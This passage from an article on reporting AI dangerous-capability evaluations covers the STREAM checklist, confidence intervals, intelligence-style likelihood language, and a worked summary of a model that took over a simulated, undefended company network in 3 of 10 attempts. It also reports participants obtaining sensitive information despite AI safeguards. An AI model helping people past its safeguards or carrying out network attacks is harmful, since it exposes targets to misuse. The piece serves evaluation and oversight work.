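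Another headline figure, given in the study's abstract, is that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the AI systems' safeguards. According to the main text, however, 89.6% gave *no indication* of difficulty in their written reflections. The questions that prompted those reflections did not mention safeguards, so some participants may have had trouble and not thought to say so. The researchers nevertheless conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse. That may be true, but asking participants directly would have given better evidence.

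The study also shows why novices' results are a poor guide to the worst case. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, while AI systems working alone scored 49%. Someone who copied the AI's answers might have done better than most of the participants.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Most of these problems are easier to spot when a report gives the underlying numbers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 28-item checklist for the reports that developers publish with new AI systems, often called system cards. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge, though they expect much of it to suit other subjects. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each item.

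STREAM asks for the number of questions and, if the developer used only part of a longer test, how it chose them. It also asks for a confidence interval or similar measure of uncertainty, and full marks also require the number of runs. Developers should say whether refusals affected the results, for instance by giving the number of questions the system refused to answer, because a refusal scored as a failure can make a capable system look weak. The checklist has no item for runs that crashed or that the evaluators repeated, although a few of those could easily change a result based on ten runs.

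STREAM is most useful for its guidance on interpreting results. Developers should state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. They should also state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether there was any notable disagreement. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

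McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the STREAM standard and still mislead, because STREAM covers only the reporting and not the quality of the test. One of their examples of good reporting gives an average score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The interval's width matches the variation between runs given in another of their examples, so it seems to cover only further runs of the same questions. If the test had 48 pass-or-fail questions and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, an interval for new questions of the same kind would be about twice as wide. The standard does not require developers to say which kind of interval they are reporting.

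Government guidance is newer. According to Arawjo, NIST's draft on automated benchmark tests calls for confidence intervals to quantify uncertainty, and Canada's guidance calls for evaluators to reduce the errors of automated graders. The Canadian document, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026), describes good reporting as necessary for informed decisions and meaningful oversight. Arawjo complains that neither document explains which methods to use for small samples. An evaluator could follow the advice on intervals and still report a Wald interval of 0% to 0% after zero successes in ten trials.

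*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025, which predate it. OpenAI's safety results for Astra concern cybersecurity, but under STREAM the refusal rate would lose marks for sample size and interpretation because OpenAI gave neither the number of attempts nor a minimum acceptable rate. Anthropic's estimate of how fast its research is accelerating, in the Mythos 5.2 system card, would do better on uncertainty and interpretation because Anthropic gave a 95% interval and a threshold of 2.

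The US intelligence community's directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, separates likelihood from confidence, which ordinary language does not clearly distinguish. *Likelihood* is how probable an event is, and analysts express it with fixed terms such as "likely" (55% to 80%) and "very likely" (80% to 95%). *Confidence* is how good the basis for the judgement is, including the quality of the sources. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers would confuse them. The directive has no rule about sample size, because analysts can rarely count their evidence.

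The distinction between probability and confidence suits small evaluations well. An evaluator may think it 84% probable that a system exceeds a threshold but have low confidence in that figure because it depends on one task. Fixed verbal terms for probability are less suitable because their definitions vary. A probability of 84% is "very likely" in an American intelligence report but "likely" on the IPCC's scale, so an evaluator should always give the number.

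### One page for three successes in ten

The summary below applies this to the first test of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network. The dissent and the threshold of one success in five are invented for the example. The other entries come from AISI's evaluation or are calculated from its counts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and threshold | Would the system complete this attack more than one time in five? |
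| Counts | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts. The next best system completed none in 10. |
| Interval | 11% to 61% (95% credible interval, with all rates equally probable beforehand) |
| Probability of exceeding the threshold | 84% |
| Assumptions that move it | The probability is 46% for someone who expected a rate near 10% and gave that view the weight of ten runs. |
| Confidence in the assessment | Low, because it rests on ten attempts at one task. |
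| Known direction of bias | Probably too high for a defended network, since this one had no active defenders. Probably too low for a rich attacker, since performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. |
| What further testing would change | After 20 more attempts, the probability would be 11% with no further successes and at least 97% with seven or more. Only a different test could show what happens on a defended network. |
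| Dissent | One evaluator would give more weight to partial progress, because the system completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and the next best completed 16. |

The page uses a credible interval because readers tend to treat any interval as a range that probably contains the true rate. The line on assumptions shows how the result changes if they don't accept the prior.

The jump from 46% to 84% may not affect the decision. Both figures are far above the 5% cut-off that applies if a harmful release is 19 times as bad as a needless delay. A decision maker who accepts those losses and regards crossing the threshold as dangerous would delay the release at either figure. Someone who thought the two mistakes equally bad would have a cut-off of 50%, which lies between the two figures, and would need to settle the argument about the prior first.

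In a real summary, the evaluators would also record under "Counts" how many attempts crashed, were repeated or were left out, and why. If two failed attempts had been discarded as technical faults, counting them would make the record three in twelve and lower the probability of exceeding the threshold from 84% to 75%.

Many readers will see only the headline, so it has to survive on its own. A poor version would be:

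> The AI system can take over corporate networks 30% of the time, although there is some uncertainty around this figure.

This hides the ten attempts behind a percentage, drops the fact that the network was simulated and undefended, and ends with the kind of vague warning that cost the most trust in the experiments. A better version is longer:

> The AI system took over a simulated, undefended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. We estimate an 84% probability that its success rate on this test is above our 20% threshold, or 46% if we start by assuming that such attacks rarely succeed.
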